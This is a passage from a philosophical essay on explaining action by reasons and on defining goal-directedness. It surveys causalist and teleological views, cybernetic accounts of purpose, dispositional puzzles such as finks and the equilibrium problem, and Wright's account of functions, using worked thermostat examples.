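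The climber example shows that an attitude and a belief can cause the movement they give someone reason to make without that movement being an intentional action. Davidson had already said, in a footnote to the 1963 paper, that his two conditions are not jointly sufficient, and by 1973 he despaired of saying what the right kind of causing is. The example counts against causalism as a definition of acting for a reason. But the weaker claim that reasons are among the causes of what we do survives, because the example doesn't show anyone acting for a reason that plays no part in causing the action.

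### What the action was directed at

Arthur Collins proposed explaining actions by their outcomes instead of by the desires that precede them. Grigore's *Explaining Actions* (2022) reconstructs his view, which is modelled on the regulation of body temperature. We shiver in the cold and sweat in the heat, and our temperature stays much the same. Similarly, a helmsman turns the wheel one way or the other as wind and currents push the boat off its heading. In both cases, the responses vary with the disturbance but preserve the same outcome, and Collins thought we explain the responses by that outcome.

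It is less obvious what someone who switches on a light is compensating for. Collins answered that someone who flips the switch in order to have light is disposed to do something else if that fails, such as changing the bulb or trying a lamp. He accepted that people generally want what they are trying to get, and that desires may play a part in producing actions, but he denied that we refer to those desires when we give reasons.

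Grigore asks what distinguishes compensation from coincidence. If a helmsman fell asleep at the wheel and his twitches happened to cancel every gust, the boat would hold its course, but he wouldn't be keeping it there. Collins could say that this man would not have corrected for a different gust, whereas a helmsman who was awake would have. That seems right, but the obvious explanation is that the helmsman who is awake turns the wheel because he feels the boat swing. Collins required a causal link of this sort for body temperature but left open whether human action requires one. If it does, he can still deny that the helmsman's desire explains what the helmsman does, but his account of action must include causes.

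George Wilson and Scott Sehon treat the fact that someone directed her behaviour at a goal as basic rather than made up of causal facts. Sehon calls this view teleological realism. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, sets out the two principles behind it, that agents act in ways appropriate for achieving their goals, given their circumstances and states of mind, and that their goals are of value from their point of view. To find out which goal an action had, we ask what the agent would have done if things had been different, and look for the goal that makes most sense of the answers. If Al mowed his lawn this morning, for example, we can ask whether he would have done so if his neighbour had been away, and whether he would have got up to do it at a thoroughly inconvenient time as long as she was asleep next door.

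Sehon can therefore answer the two-reasons argument by saying that Al mowed his lawn out of revenge because he directed his mowing at revenge. This may seem only to restate what needed explaining, but Löhrer replies that the causalist is in the same position. Each side points to a fact, causal or teleological, that supposedly makes the explanation true, and neither has independent evidence for its choice. He calls this a stalemate. Causalists can say that at least everyone believes in causes, but they also need causes that work in the right way, and they haven't yet said what that way is.

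G. F. Schueler is suspicious of the phrase "in the right way" because he thinks it is normative and so has no place in a purely causal explanation. His own view, that reasons explain why an agent has her purpose, can account for how Al came to want revenge. It is less clear how his view deals with the two-reasons argument, since Al might have counted both his schedule and his grievance as reasons to mow but acted on only one.

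Asking what someone would have done can also give the wrong answer about why they acted. A reviewer of Sehon's *Free Will and Action Explanation* (2016) imagines Joe, who turns up his radio and may have wanted to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. If he would have turned it up even with his wife out, that suggests the cat was his target. But he could still have done it to annoy his wife, since he might have thought of the cat only if she had been out. Sehon thinks that Joe's goal explains the facts about what he would have done, rather than the reverse. In that case, those facts are only evidence about his goal, and sometimes misleading evidence. Causalists face a similar problem, because the radio would still have been loud if the other reason had replaced Joe's actual one.

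Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, grants that anti-causalists have met the original challenge but asks them to explain why people who have a reason to do something are more likely to do it. We should expect this if reasons help to cause actions, but otherwise the match looks like an enormous coincidence. Wilson answered a closely related question by saying it is a fundamental fact about agency that people don't try to do things unless they think doing them might promote some objective. That may be true, but calling the fact fundamental doesn't explain why it holds.

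The new argument supports the claim that reasons cause actions better than it supports the claim that causing an action is what makes something the reason for which a person acted. Capraru separates these claims, and notes that Wilson seems willing to allow the first while Sehon rejects it. One could agree with Capraru that Al's grievance helped get him out to his mower, and with Sehon that the mowing was an act of revenge because of the goal at which Al directed it.

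Stoutland doubts that citing a goal always explains an action. In his example, he waves at a friend across the street because she waved at him, not as a means to anything. Saying that he was waving describes what he meant by moving his arm, while her wave explains why he did it. He argues that Sehon mistakes a description of what the agent was doing for an explanation of why he did it. Stoutland also thinks that many everyday explanations of action are causal in a broad sense that does not involve strict laws, so he agrees with neither side.

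### Norm and the Martians

Mele devised a test case for the non-causal view. Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his intention, paralyse his body, and then use electrical jolts to move his muscles so that he climbs the ladder as planned. They would release him at once if they detected any sign that he was about to change his mind.

Norm's behaviour fits his plans and goals, so on Sehon's account he seems to be climbing in order to get his hat. Mele holds that Norm isn't acting at all, because the Martians are moving his body. Sehon replies that Norm is acting. He argues that if Norm had been about to squeeze a trigger and kill someone, and the Martians had moved his finger as he intended, we would hold him fully responsible. The reviewer of *Free Will and Action Explanation* answers that we would hold Norm responsible for squeezing the trigger only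 if we already thought he had squeezed it.

Sehon also compares Norm with Jane, whose index finger is paralysed. A device that doctors put in her brain detects when she is about to move the finger, and another in the finger moves it just as she had planned. Sehon says we would treat these movements like any of her other actions. The reviewer disagrees and thinks that, in a similar case, the computer rather than the patient moves the patient's hand. But healthy nerves also carry signals by a mechanism that nobody controls step by step, and it is hard to see why replacing them with wires should make such a difference.

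In another version of the story, the Martians start moving Norm's body before he has formed any desire or intention to climb. Sehon accepts that Norm is not acting in this version, and argues that his own theory implies this. He says Norm would be amazed to find himself going up a ladder, which would make no sense if he were climbing to get his hat. The reviewer points out that people can be surprised by their own actions, as when someone lost in thought walks into the kitchen because there are freshly baked cookies there. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the person in the kitchen can choose to leave, whereas Norm cannot stop climbing.

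Norm is also a problem for Davidson's two conditions. His intention helps to cause his climb, since the Martians read it and act on it. Buckareff discusses a similar example by Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist decides to produce exactly the movements that a man intends to make. Many causalists say that the man doesn't act, because the causal chain from his intention to his movements includes another agent's decision. The neurophysiologist decides how the man's body moves, even if she always chooses to match his intentions. Jane's device makes no such choice, which may be why her case seems different. So Mele's example shows that it matters how an agent's movements come to match her plans. This is awkward for Sehon, who holds that the causal history of behaviour is irrelevant to whether it is an action. But it doesn't support the bare claim that actions are movements caused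 by reasons, because Norm's climb meets that condition too.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

If someone can have two reasons for an action and act on only one, she can also be wrong about which one it was. In Davidson's example, you poison Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. You may sincerely believe you did it out of mercy and be mistaken. Davidson thought such mistakes were rare enough that it usually makes no sense to ask people how they know their own reasons.

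Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested this kind of self-knowledge in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, they then handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice, but on three of these trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had as long as they liked.

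Participants spotted the switch immediately in only 13% of the 354 manipulated trials. Even counting people who said later that they had noticed something odd, the figure was no more than 26%. The rest explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact turned down. The researchers found no substantial difference between these explanations and those for genuine choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were. They called the effect choice blindness.

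Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. These answers are the most informative, because a man who picked a woman without earrings can't have picked her for her earrings, although the reason he gave was sincere and specific. Other answers were less clear. "She looks nice" could have been true of both faces, and a few people mentioned features of the face they had originally picked, so they seem to have remained partly aware of their real reasons.

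The experiment doesn't show that people choose faces without reasons. Someone might have picked a face for its smile and, a few seconds later, made up a different reason for choosing the photograph in front of her. The experiment also doesn't show how often people are wrong about their reasons when nobody has deceived them. The participants understandably believed that the choice they were explaining was theirs, and it was a quick choice between strangers' faces with nothing at stake. The woman running for the last train, by contrast, knows why she is running while she runs, and she would stop if someone told her that the train had been cancelled.

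Causalists and their opponents can both accept the result. A causalist can say that the earrings did not cause the choice, and Sehon can say that getting the woman with earrings was not the man's purpose in choosing. The finding is a problem only for someone who thinks that a person's reason was whatever she sincerely says it was. The researchers did not need to examine anyone's brain to tell that some of the stated reasons were false, because they had seen which photograph each person picked.

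## Purpose defined by behaviour: feedback, plasticity and persistence

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* to define purpose by what an observer can see from outside. They wanted a definition that would apply in the same way to a cat, a torpedo and a person lifting a glass of water.

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to a wartime device that Wiener and Bigelow were trying to build for anti-aircraft guns. The device had to predict where a plane would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the difference between the current state of affairs and an intended one. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, grew partly out of this idea.

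### From any behaviour to predictive behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues counted as behaviour any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that is detectable from outside. They ignored what the thing is made of and how it works inside, and considered only its input (outside events that modify it) and its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings).

They first separated active from passive behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive because its energy comes from the arm that threw it. A soaring bird's is also passive, because the energy it uses stays outside it, in the moving air.

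"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event, as when a homing torpedo hits a ship. The paper classes all other active behaviour as purposeless, or random.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. The makers of a roulette wheel design it to have no goal. A clock's designer has a purpose, and the clock runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move towards any particular final condition. People use guns for definite purposes, but they can also fire them at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how a gun works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is intrinsically purposeful. Engineers had coined the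 word "servomechanism" for such machines.

The next distinction is whether behaviour uses feedback. In negative feedback, the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour, and signals from the goal restrain output that would otherwise overshoot it. Positive feedback adds to the input instead. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, gives the example of a microphone that is too close to a loudspeaker and picks up its own amplified sound until the system howls. A snake strikes at a frog without feedback, because the strike is over before a signal from its eyes could reach its muscles. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

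Finally, behaviour with feedback may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a higher order of prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow requires a higher order still. The paper suggests that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how high an order of prediction they can manage.

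These classes are not entirely consistent. One of the paper's examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback is a machine that cannot detect light but that someone has set to run into a lamp. But its owner could just as easily set it to run in a random direction, and the paper denies that a gun is purposeful because it can be fired at random.

### Taylor's objections and the pursuing car

The words "may be interpreted" are a problem for the whole scheme. A guest at a New Year's Eve party may interpret the clock as working towards midnight, an event with which its hands will reach a definite correlation. If it is enough that someone can interpret the clock this way, the clock is purposeful after all. If the interpretation also has to be correct, we need to know what would make it correct.

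Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that this vagueness left their definition "operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept because they found it useful. They also argued that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects that outcome, not a sequence of muscle contractions, and the movements follow automatically. This may well be true, but it concerns what happens inside people, so we can't use it to decide how to interpret a torpedo.

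Their narrower definition counts behaviour as teleological if its own error controls it. This looks more exact, but someone still has to decide which state is the purpose, because they defined the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". They pointed out that teleology in this narrower sense is not opposed to determinism.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noticed that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's definition of behaviour covers a perfectly still object whenever the things around it move, such as a milestone when traffic passes. They also never defined "correlation", and Taylor took them to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. This makes their condition for reaching a goal very weak, because even a bullet that misses its target and lodges in a tree has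 reached a definite spatial relationship with the tree. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed these comments with a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener and a rejoinder by Taylor. In a passage of the reply quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, Rosenblueth and Wiener describe a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports another of their examples, in which a weapon's mechanism directs it at innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. If this is possible, the goal of a machine's behaviour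 cannot simply be whatever its designer had in mind.

The car example shows how similar the two kinds of behaviour can be, since the man on the road should jump behind a tree in either case. But Rosenblueth and Wiener told their readers the car's goal at the start. An observer who wasn't told it would have to work out whether the goal was to run the man down, chase him out of town or reach a place he happened to be walking towards.

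Taylor admitted in his rejoinder that he should have said what he took purposes to be, and he now appealed to beliefs and desires. He allowed that a belief could be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor also observed that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are. The woman running along the platform knows her purpose without doing so. A defender of the 1943 definition could answer that it concerns what a purpose is, not how people know their own purposes.

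Taylor added that the thesis was not new. More than thirty years earlier, Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* had reviewed a nearly identical one that used thermostats and steam engines as examples. Perry provisionally defined an action as having a purpose when it is determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. This definition depends on what the agent expects, so it is closer to Taylor's view than to Rosenblueth and Wiener's.

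### A thermostat that corrects every error and never arrives

Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that a machine guided by feedback can still miss its goal. They described one that steers towards a moving light but turns too sharply. It overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoots further on the other side, until it misses the light. They compared this to the movements of patients with damage to a part of the brain called the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

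A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that a thermostat can both heat and cool a room, and that it checks the temperature every ten minutes. The error, *e*, is the number of degrees by which the room is too warm. After each check, the device changes the temperature by *k* times the error, in the opposite direction. The number *k* measures how strongly it responds. The next error is then

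*e* − *ke* = (1 − *k*)*e*

Someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees in a room that is at 25. If *k* is 0.5, each error is half the previous one, so the errors are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. If *k* is 2.2, each error is −1.2 times the previous one, so the errors are 5, −6, 7.2 and −8.64, and the room goes from 25 degrees to 14, then 27.2, then 11.36. The thermostat still cools the room whenever it is too warm and heats it whenever it is too cold, but it overshoots by more each time, so the room never settles at 20 degrees.

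The error shrinks only if *k* is between 0 and 2. If *k* is 1, the first correction brings the room to 20 degrees. If *k* is between 1 and 2, the temperature overshoots by less each time. If *k* is 2, the room swings between 25 and 15 degrees forever.

Suppose an electrician has wired another thermostat backwards, so that *k* is −0.2. This is positive feedback, because the device heats a room that is already too warm. The errors are 5, 6, 7.2 and 8.64, the same sizes as when *k* was 2.2. Someone who recorded only how far each room was from 20 degrees could not tell the two devices apart. Yet the oversensitive thermostat pushes the temperature towards 20 degrees every time, while the backwards one pushes it away. If the oversensitive thermostat has 20 degrees as its goal and the backwards one does not, having a goal cannot depend only on how close a system comes to it.

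### Plasticity and persistence

In the 1950s and 1960s, Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to describe the pattern of goal-directed behaviour more precisely. According to Tugby, they and other theorists in this tradition relied on two main ideas:

- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes.
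- A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if, within certain limits, it compensates for disturbances so as to stay on course for that outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated for it.

Braithwaite concentrated on plasticity. He used "variancy" for the range of surrounding conditions in which a system would reach the outcome. Sommerhoff defined adaptation partly by what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Nagel used both plasticity and persistence. He called the resulting account the system-property theory because it treats being goal-directed as a current property of a system.

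In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau simplifies one of Nagel's examples. Water makes up about 90% of a mammal's blood. After the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it. These changes bring the concentration back to about 90%. The system is plastic because it can reach that level from too much water or too little, and persistent because it compensates when the animal drinks or sweats again.

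A homing torpedo is also plastic and persistent. The snake's strike is plastic, since the snake can hit frogs in different places, but it is not persistent, because the snake cannot adjust the strike once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues divided the two cases in the same way, by whether they involve feedback. But plasticity and persistence describe what a system achieves without specifying the mechanism.

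Neither definition mentions a mind, a designer or a history of natural selection. On the system-property theory, even a machine that came together by accident could have a goal. The theory's supporters had good reason to leave designers out, because they wanted to explain goals in purely causal terms, and explaining a machine's goal by its designer's intention would only explain one purpose by another.

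### A cat at an empty mousehole

Both definitions depend on outcomes that a system reaches or stays on course for, so they have trouble with failure. Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing ever emerges. The cat wants a mouse but does not catch one by any route, and there may be no mouse behind the wall. Lowell Nissen called accounts like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories, because they let us ascribe a goal to a kind of system only after we have seen such systems reach it. They do not account for the large amount of behaviour that never reaches its goal.

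The obvious repair is to say that the cat is crouching in order to catch a mouse if, had one come out, the cat would have persisted until it caught it. This condition is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns circumstances that did not arise. It doesn't contain the words "goal" or "intention", so the causal theorist can accept it.

Tugby argues that such repairs run into the same difficulties that philosophers met when they tried to define dispositions, which are properties such as fragility and solubility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. C. B. Martin challenged the definition of a live electrical wire as one that would pass a current if a conductor touched it. He imagined a device that philosophers call a fink, which cuts the power at the instant of contact. Until then the wire is live, even though no current would flow if a conductor touched it.

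The cat example can also include a fink. Suppose the cat's owner is about to walk in with some salmon and would hold it out the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse and not catch it, but it is still crouching there to catch a mouse. Nissen gave a similar example of someone who wants to unlock a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock.

David Lewis tried to rule out finks by holding the thing's relevant internal properties fixed for long enough to produce the effect. For the cat, we would ask what it would do if a mouse appeared and the cat's psychological state stayed the same. This solves the salmon case, but it doesn't help when something outside interferes without changing the internal properties. Alexander Bird's example is a pile of uranium, which is disposed to undergo a chain reaction above a certain mass, although boron rods would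 absorb the radiation and prevent it. Tugby gives a similar example of a bird of prey that is hunting even though it would miss, because its prey cast unusual shadows that confuse it.

Andrew Woodfield, who was not a system-property theorist, considered adding that the outcome would have occurred if there had been no obstacles. Tugby thinks this leaves the theorist with no good way to specify what counts as an obstacle. Nobody could finish a list of everything that might stop a cat from catching a mouse. If we instead define an obstacle as whatever stops the outcome, we have said only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it, which is true of any cat and any mouse.

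Requiring success in every case may be too strict. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that something has a disposition if it would produce the effect in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A cat that would catch the mouse in one plausible situation out of five might then qualify. Tugby lists this among the more promising recent proposals, but notes that critics have raised another worry about triviality. We would have to specify a suitable proportion without choosing it to fit the answer we already have.

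The oversensitive thermostat is a harder case than the cat. We can imagine the cat succeeding if we supply a mouse and remove the salmon. But as long as *k* is 2.2, the thermostat will fail from every starting temperature except exactly 20 degrees, even in a perfectly sealed room. To make it succeed, we would have to change the device itself by changing *k*.

The 1943 definition deals better with this thermostat, since error controls everything the thermostat does. A theorist could require only that a system always respond in the direction of the outcome, whether or not it gets there. That condition would include the oversensitive thermostat and exclude the backwards one. It would not help with the cat, which is crouching motionless and has no mouse to respond to.

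### One crouch, several goals

Scheffler's example also raises the question of why the cat's goal is a mouse in particular, since its crouch would look the same if it were waiting for a bird. A counterfactual test, which identifies the cat's goal by what it would go after if given the chance, doesn't settle this. As Scheffler pointed out, the cat would go after a bowl of cream as well as a mouse, so the test would also give it the goal of getting cream, which had nothing to do with why it was crouching at the hole.

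Tugby compares this with another problem about dispositions, which Lewis illustrated with a styrofoam dish. The dish is not fragile, but striking it makes a noise that so annoys a man nearby that he tears it to pieces. A simple counterfactual test would wrongly classify the dish as fragile, because it would break if struck. Similarly, what the cat would do if cream arrived shows that it likes cream, not that it is waiting for some.

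A better question is whether the cat would have crouched there if it had not smelled a mouse. The answer distinguishes a cat waiting for a mouse from one waiting for cream. But it can also mislead, as it could with Joe and his radio, because a cat that is waiting for a mouse might have crouched in the same warm spot anyway.

Systems that succeed only imperfectly raise the same problem. Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses its mark, so that it usually wounds its victims without killing them, and does so persistently and from many starting points. If we identified its goal by its results, the goal would be to wound. Bedau notes more generally that a malfunctioning system may be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state.

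A thermostat can be in the bird's position without any malfunction. Suppose that *k* is 0.5 again, but an open window lowers the temperature by one degree between checks. The errors are now 5, 1.5, −0.25, −1.125 and so on, settling at −2. At 18 degrees, the thermostat adds one degree and the window takes it away. Whatever temperature the room starts at, it ends up at 18, so the thermostat is plastic and persistent with respect to 18 degrees. Why should we say that its goal is 20 rather than 18?

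We cannot use a list of obstacles to find the goal, because we need to know the goal before we can write the list. The room would reach 20 degrees if someone closed the window, but the open window is an obstacle only if the goal is 20. If the goal were 18, closing the window would be the disturbance.

The thermostat's responses are more informative. At 20 degrees it would do nothing, whereas at 18 it is still heating. We could also look at the dial, which fits some philosophers' proposal that every goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. Such a representation would settle what the goal is even when the system never reaches it. But Tugby finds it hard to see how simple systems in general could literally have representations, and the kidneys contain nothing like a dial that someone could read to find the figure of 90%.

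### Pendulums and marbles

A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from whichever side you release it, and if you push it away, it rolls back. It is therefore plastic and persistent in reaching the bottom, but hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. The same is true of a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

Counterfactuals don't help here, because the marble passes every test. It would still have returned if it had started somewhere else or been pushed harder, as long as it stayed in the bowl. The test therefore counts a system without a goal as having one, in addition to missing true goals, as it did with the cat.

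Nagel thought that if we accept that marbles have goals, the concept will apply to nearly every process and be useless for telling them apart. Another option is to say that an equilibrium becomes a goal when people take an interest in it. Bedau replies that there are surely undiscovered living things whose goals interest no one. Conversely, a marble does not gain a goal because someone cares whether it returns to the bottom of its bowl.

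Nagel's own solution was to require more complexity. He required the variables governing a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the others at the same moment. It isn't obvious which variables he meant, so Bedau tries several versions of this condition, along with some related conditions.

| Proposed condition | Bedau's objection |
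|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | So they do if a pendulum hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the equilibrium | Gravity and magnetism both do this for a steel pendulum above a magnet |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The kidneys and muscles are not coordinated, since each responds only to the water in the blood |
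| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | In a working goal-directed system, the restoring forces balance the disturbing ones |
| The disturbing and restoring forces are independent except where the system itself links them | A bowl links them too, as you can see by smashing it |
| The causal link between disturbance and response is not simple and direct | We can make a pendulum as complicated as we like without giving it a goal |

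Nagel used the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to defend the idea that the system itself must provide the link. Two metal balls spin around a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine down. If you disconnect the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the balls. No general law of nature connects the two, only the way someone assembled the machine. Bedau replied that a bowl also has a structure. If you slice off its sides, gravity still acts on the marble but no longer returns it to the same spot.

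This is a fair answer to Nagel, but Bedau's objection to the last condition in the table is weaker. To show that complexity does not create goals, he imagines a pendulum that hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the length of the band. But the traffic changes the band's length regardless of the pendulum's position, whereas the balls on Watt's governor move because the engine's speed has changed, and their movement corrects that change. The example shows that adding causes is not enough to produce a goal, but having one part of a system register a disturbance and control the response to it may still make a difference.

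The 1943 classification offers another way to exclude the marble, since it counts only active behaviour as purposeful. When you push a marble up the side of a bowl, you supply the energy with which it rolls back down. But a candle flame burns its own fuel and recovers its shape after a puff of air, and it doesn't seem to have a goal either. The energy condition also excludes too much. A hawk soaring in search of rabbits would count as passive. The float valve in a toilet cistern, a standard example of negative feedback, would too, unless we treat the water supply as part of the device.

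Bedau concludes that no such condition will work and that value is missing from the marble's case, because its return to the bottom benefits nothing. But his examples leave open a purely causal distinction between systems that detect and correct their own errors and systems that only settle down. This distinction would group the thermostat with the governor and exclude the marble and the flame.

### Goal-directedness as a real disposition

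Tugby thinks that counterfactual definitions of goal-directedness have met enough counterexamples, despite repairs, to make an alternative worth considering, though he does not claim to have proved that such a definition is impossible. After similar failures, many philosophers who work on dispositions stopped trying to define them by what things would do and came to regard them as real features of things, often called powers. On this view, a glass would break if you dropped it because it is fragile. The counterfactual is a symptom of the fragility, and various accidents can make it misleading.

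Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness in the same way. On this view, the cat would chase a mouse because its behaviour is already directed at catching one, and the salmon would merely prevent this from showing. He proposes that being goal-directed may itself be a power that can operate from many starting points and get round obstacles. Plasticity and persistence would then describe this power, and would not have to define it in terms that leave out ends.

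The main advantage of this view is that it makes failure unsurprising. A power is a power to do something in particular even if it is never exercised, just as salt is soluble even if it never leaves its packet. Philosophers disagree about how a power can point to an effect that never happens. Some compare it to a thought about something that does not exist. Others say that a relation holds between two properties, such as being soluble and dissolving. Nick Kroll holds that to have a disposition is just to be in a state directed at an end. This links dispositions especially closely to goals, but it takes directedness at an end as basic, whereas the system-property theorists had hoped to explain it.

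A system's goal-directedness can be real and still depend on its parts. Tugby notes that a power may rest on lower-level powers without reducing to them. The thermostat's tendency to bring a room to 20 degrees presumably depends on how its sensor, switch and heater work.

The oversensitive thermostat is still awkward for this view. Salt has the power to dissolve because there are circumstances in which it would. It is much less clear that a thermostat has the power to bring a room from 25 degrees to 20 if it would fail in every circumstance that left its workings unchanged. Tugby acknowledges a related difficulty, that his account may not cover systems whose goals are impossible to achieve. He could say that the thermostat has only the power to push the temperature towards 20 degrees, which it exercises at every check, but then being directed at an outcome would not always involve a power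 to bring it about.

The appeal to powers also does not solve the equilibrium problem by itself, since a marble in a bowl is also disposed to return to the bottom. Tugby leaves open how plastic and persistent a power has to be to count as goal-directed, and thinks goal-directedness may come in degrees. If the threshold is low, most or even all powers could qualify, which the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright seems happy to accept. Anyone who does not accept this still has to explain what a thermostat has that a marble lacks, since both dispositions can be real.

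## What makes a purpose the system's own

A homing torpedo, unlike a marble in a bowl, detects and corrects its own errors. Many people would still deny that the torpedo has a purpose of its own, because engineers built it to sink ships, a captain chose the ship, and the torpedo merely does what they wanted. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, attributes a similar view to the continental philosophers who criticised cybernetics in the mid-twentieth century. They held that a goal must originate in the agent whose goal it is.

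A derived purpose is one that a thing has only because a designer or user gave it that purpose. *Functions From Regulation* uses the example of a stapler, which is for stapling paper because someone intended to make things that would do so. That intention also explains why we call a stapler defective if it won't staple. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* adds that a thing can derive a function from whatever produced it and still be unable to perform that function. So a thermostat can be for keeping a room at 20 degrees even if it is too sensitive ever to settle at that temperature.

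The objection about the torpedo conflates three questions: what the behaviour is directed at, where that direction came from, and for whom success matters. Usually the answers fit together. The torpedo is directed at a ship, engineers and a captain gave it that direction, and sinking the ship matters to their navy. But they did not in the case of Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon, whose mechanism directed it at people its designer never meant to harm. A purpose can also come from outside a person and still be her own, as when a woman wants to be a surgeon because her parents constantly talked about it.

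### Behaviour that occurs because of its effects

Larry Wright made the source of the direction part of what it is to have a goal. His work changed the debate about functions so much that Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes most of the next twenty years as refinement of his original idea. On Wright's analysis, behaviour *B* occurs for the sake of *G* when

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
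2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

This excludes the marble. Rolling downhill tends to bring it to the bottom of the bowl, but it rolls because of gravity and the slope, not because rolling has that result.

The second condition again raises the suspicion that explaining something by its purpose requires a later event to cause an earlier one. The philosopher Justin Garson asks how filtering blood can explain why a kidney is there, if the kidney has to be there before it can filter blood.

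Natural selection can explain what makes a purpose the system's own without appealing to future causes or a designer. Suppose a moth folds its wings and drops when it hears a bat. In the past, moths that dropped escaped more often than moths that flew on, and they passed the tendency to their offspring. Today's moth drops because dropping has tended to lead to escape. The biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar point using the idea of an evolved genetic program. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the program exists before the behaviour begins, so the goal doesn't have to act backwards in time. Evolution itself isn't aiming at anything, but Okasha notes that this doesn't rule out its products having goals.

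Learning by reward does something similar within one lifetime. A rat presses a lever, gets sugar solution and presses more often, so its later presses occur because earlier ones brought sugar. The psychologist B. F. Skinner called both processes selection by consequences. He also claimed that operant behaviour, which is shaped by its results, is "essentially the field of purpose". Ringen, in *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism*, found fairly restricted support for this claim.

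Douglas Porpora disagreed, arguing in *Operant Conditioning and Teleology* (1980) that explanations by conditioning are not teleological, because the rat's past rewards, rather than the results of the present press, explain why it presses. One reply is that we need to explain why the rat presses more often than it did last week, and the results of pressing do explain that. But a rat that presses out of pure habit also meets Wright's conditions. Its habit exists because pressing tends to bring sugar, even if the rat no longer wants any. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* (1985) suggests that the ordinary idea of a goal is closely tied to belief and desire, which would explain why pressing out of habit does not seem to be directed at a goal.

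We can also be wrong about what an animal is doing now if we infer its goal from its history of selection. Wright described freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that their goal is to stay in roughly constant light, but he thought the movement's function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but agrees that the goal and the function can differ. Selection may have favoured the movement only because fewer predators could see the plankton's ancestors in dim water, but the plankton respond to light and would follow a lamp even into danger.

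The man who sneezed because there was pollen in the air raises a similar problem. He had no purpose in sneezing, but presumably we sneeze because it tends to clear the nose, so his sneeze seems to meet both of Wright's conditions. Okasha observes that we can generally attribute a behaviour's goal to the animal, but we can't always do this with its function. A swallow flying south has the goal of reaching a warmer place, but the man didn't have the goal of clearing his nose.

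### Nissen's objections to Wright

In *Discussion*, a reply to Wright, Nissen denies that deliberate human actions fit the analysis. The woman on the platform runs because she believes that running will get her to the train. If the train had already left, running would have had no tendency to get her home, but she would have run anyway.

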